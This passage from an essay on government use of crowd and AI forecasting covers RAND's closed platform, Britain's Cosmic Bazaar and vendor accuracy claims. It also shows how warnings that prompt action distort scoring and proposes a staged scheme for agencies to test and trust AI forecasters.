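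RAND keeps an archive of its closed forecasting platform, which had 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions. RAND says the crowd's estimates informed its research and policy analysis. The archive preserves accuracy rankings and the history of each scored question, but readers can't tell from these whether the forecasts changed any decision. It has scores for 298 questions, and if some of the other 111 were still open when the platform closed, they may never get official scores. The closure also removes one of ForecastBench's sources of market questions.

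The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged the US government to resume its own study of crowd forecasting as a complement to traditional intelligence analysis.

The British government has its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies had been using it since April 2020 to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. INFER (2023), another forecasting platform, reported that by February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. The two platforms then began asking the same questions about technology and comparing the answers. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister, still lists crowd forecasting among its projects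 but does not mention AI forecasters.

British intelligence reports don't normally give numerical probabilities. The UK government says analysts use set terms such as "unlikely" so that readers don't take judgements as overly precise. A published yardstick defines "unlikely" as roughly 25% to 35%, so the health ministry can't use the term to decide whether to act when its threshold is 32%. Alexander expects the public to make the opposite mistake with AI, accepting an 11% forecast from a machine that they would have dismissed as falsely precise from a person.

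Central banks have long collected human forecasts. The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a similar survey. The *Financial Times* test of AI on interest-rate decisions was about outsiders predicting a central bank, so it isn't evidence of what central banks themselves use.

Official use of AI forecasters is largely undocumented. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which British intelligence bodies commissioned, studied how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to ministers, a broader subject than forecasting. The Government Analysis Function, which represents analysts in the British civil service, described AI that predicts policy outcomes as one of three possible futures. Neither document describes a decision that was based on an AI forecaster. Governments may use such systems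 secretly, but then outsiders can't examine the systems' track records.

Most public claims of government use come from vendors and advocates. SCSP (2025), a US think tank that promotes AI for national security, cited reports that commercial systems had predicted events leading up to the invasion of Ukraine. Such reports omit any invasions the same systems predicted that never happened. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* quotes the head of Rhombus Power, which says it works only for the US government and its allies. He claimed that about 25,000 of its system's 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate. That is 78%, but if 22% of the events happened, a program that always answered No would have done just as well. Without the probabilities and the questions, readers can infer almost nothing about the system's skill from this figure.

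### Warnings that prevent the event

Once officials act on forecasts, the forecasts become harder to score. Suppose a system correctly gives an attack a 60% chance if nobody intervenes. Officials tighten security, which cuts the risk to 15%. The table shows the expected Brier scores of this warning and of a complacent forecast of 15%:

| Forecast | If nobody acts | If officials act |
|---|---|---|
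| 60% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.44 | 0.13 |

If officials act on a system's warning and prevent the event, that system scores worse than one that saw little risk. A system's record may therefore look worse the more useful its warnings are. Forecasts can also cause the events they predict, for example if a published warning that a bank may fail leads depositors to withdraw their money.

Asking for two forecasts, one if officials act and one if they don't, solves part of the problem, because the evaluator can score whichever applies. An accurate system might put the risk at 15% if officials act and 60% if they don't. But if officials always act on such warnings, evaluators can never test the 60% forecast. A system that gave the same two forecasts when the risk was 15% either way would get the same score.

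Kayyem measures success in disaster management by the harm avoided, for example 4,000 deaths where there might have been 100,000. Nobody observes the 100,000, and if that figure comes from the system that issued the warning, the evaluation of the system relies partly on its own output.

An evaluator can still score part of the record without the agency's actions affecting the results. One option is to score only questions the agency can't influence, such as a foreign election. Another is to score only forecasts too low to trigger action, although this doesn't test high-probability warnings.

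For low-stakes decisions, the agency can also choose at random whether to act when the probability is close to the threshold. If the health ministry's threshold is 30% and the probability is 31%, the wrong choice costs an expected £1 million out of a possible £100 million, and the ministry can learn from the random choices how often the event happens when it doesn't act. Few officials would accept a coin toss about an attack, but customs inspectors could easily use one to decide which borderline shipments to open.

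### Adopting a system in stages

An agency can avoid the feedback problem at first by recording forecasts that no official sees. It can then give the system more influence as the evidence grows:

| Stage | What officials see | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing | Enough questions have passed their deadlines |
| Compare | Scores only | 90% chance that the system is no more than 0.01 worse than the current method |
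| Advise | Forecasts, after recording their own | 95% chance that the system is better |
| Rely | Forecasts that trigger named, reversible steps | – |

These numbers are examples, and an agency should choose its own before the first forecast. If the agency currently relies on the crowd, the system with 100 questions and an apparent edge of 0.02 would reach the advice stage, because there is a 97% chance that it is no more than 0.01 worse than the crowd. The prior alone would give 84%, which is too low to pass, so every system needs a record. The same system would not qualify for reliance, because the chance that it is better than the crowd is only 77%. With 400 questions and the same average edge, that chance would be 98%.

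In the logging stage, the agency should use its own questions. Harvard Kennedy School reports that Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, wants researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about. Good Judgment makes a similar point, noting that one of the benchmark's example market questions was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Staff should forecast the same questions so the agency learns how good its alternative to the AI system is. With its own record, the agency also doesn't have to rely on the results a vendor chooses to advertise.

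At the advice stage, officials write down their own probability before they see the system's, then revise it if they wish. This way they still get the forecasting practice that Harford values, and the agency can check whether the advice improves their scores. The agency should keep the system's forecasts sealed for a random fifth of the questions so that part of the record stays free of feedback.

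The agency should apply the conditions separately to each type of question. A system might meet them for monthly trade figures while its ten-year forecasts are still unresolved. If officials need a ten-year forecast now, they can consult the system as one opinion among several and apply the discount for untested questions.

The agency also needs rules for withdrawing trust. For example, it could suspend a system if at least 5 of its first 20 forecasts of 90% turn out wrong. If the questions were independent, an accurate system would have about a 4% chance of being suspended, and a system whose 90% forecasts came true only 70% of the time would have a 76% chance. To limit false alarms, the agency should check only on dates fixed in advance.

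When the underlying model changes, the agency should return the system to the comparison stage. The old model's record can serve as the prior for the new one, with extra uncertainty because the two may differ. The agency can do this only if it knows whenever the model changes, so the contract should require the vendor to announce each change. If the vendor refuses, the system shouldn't go beyond the logging stage.
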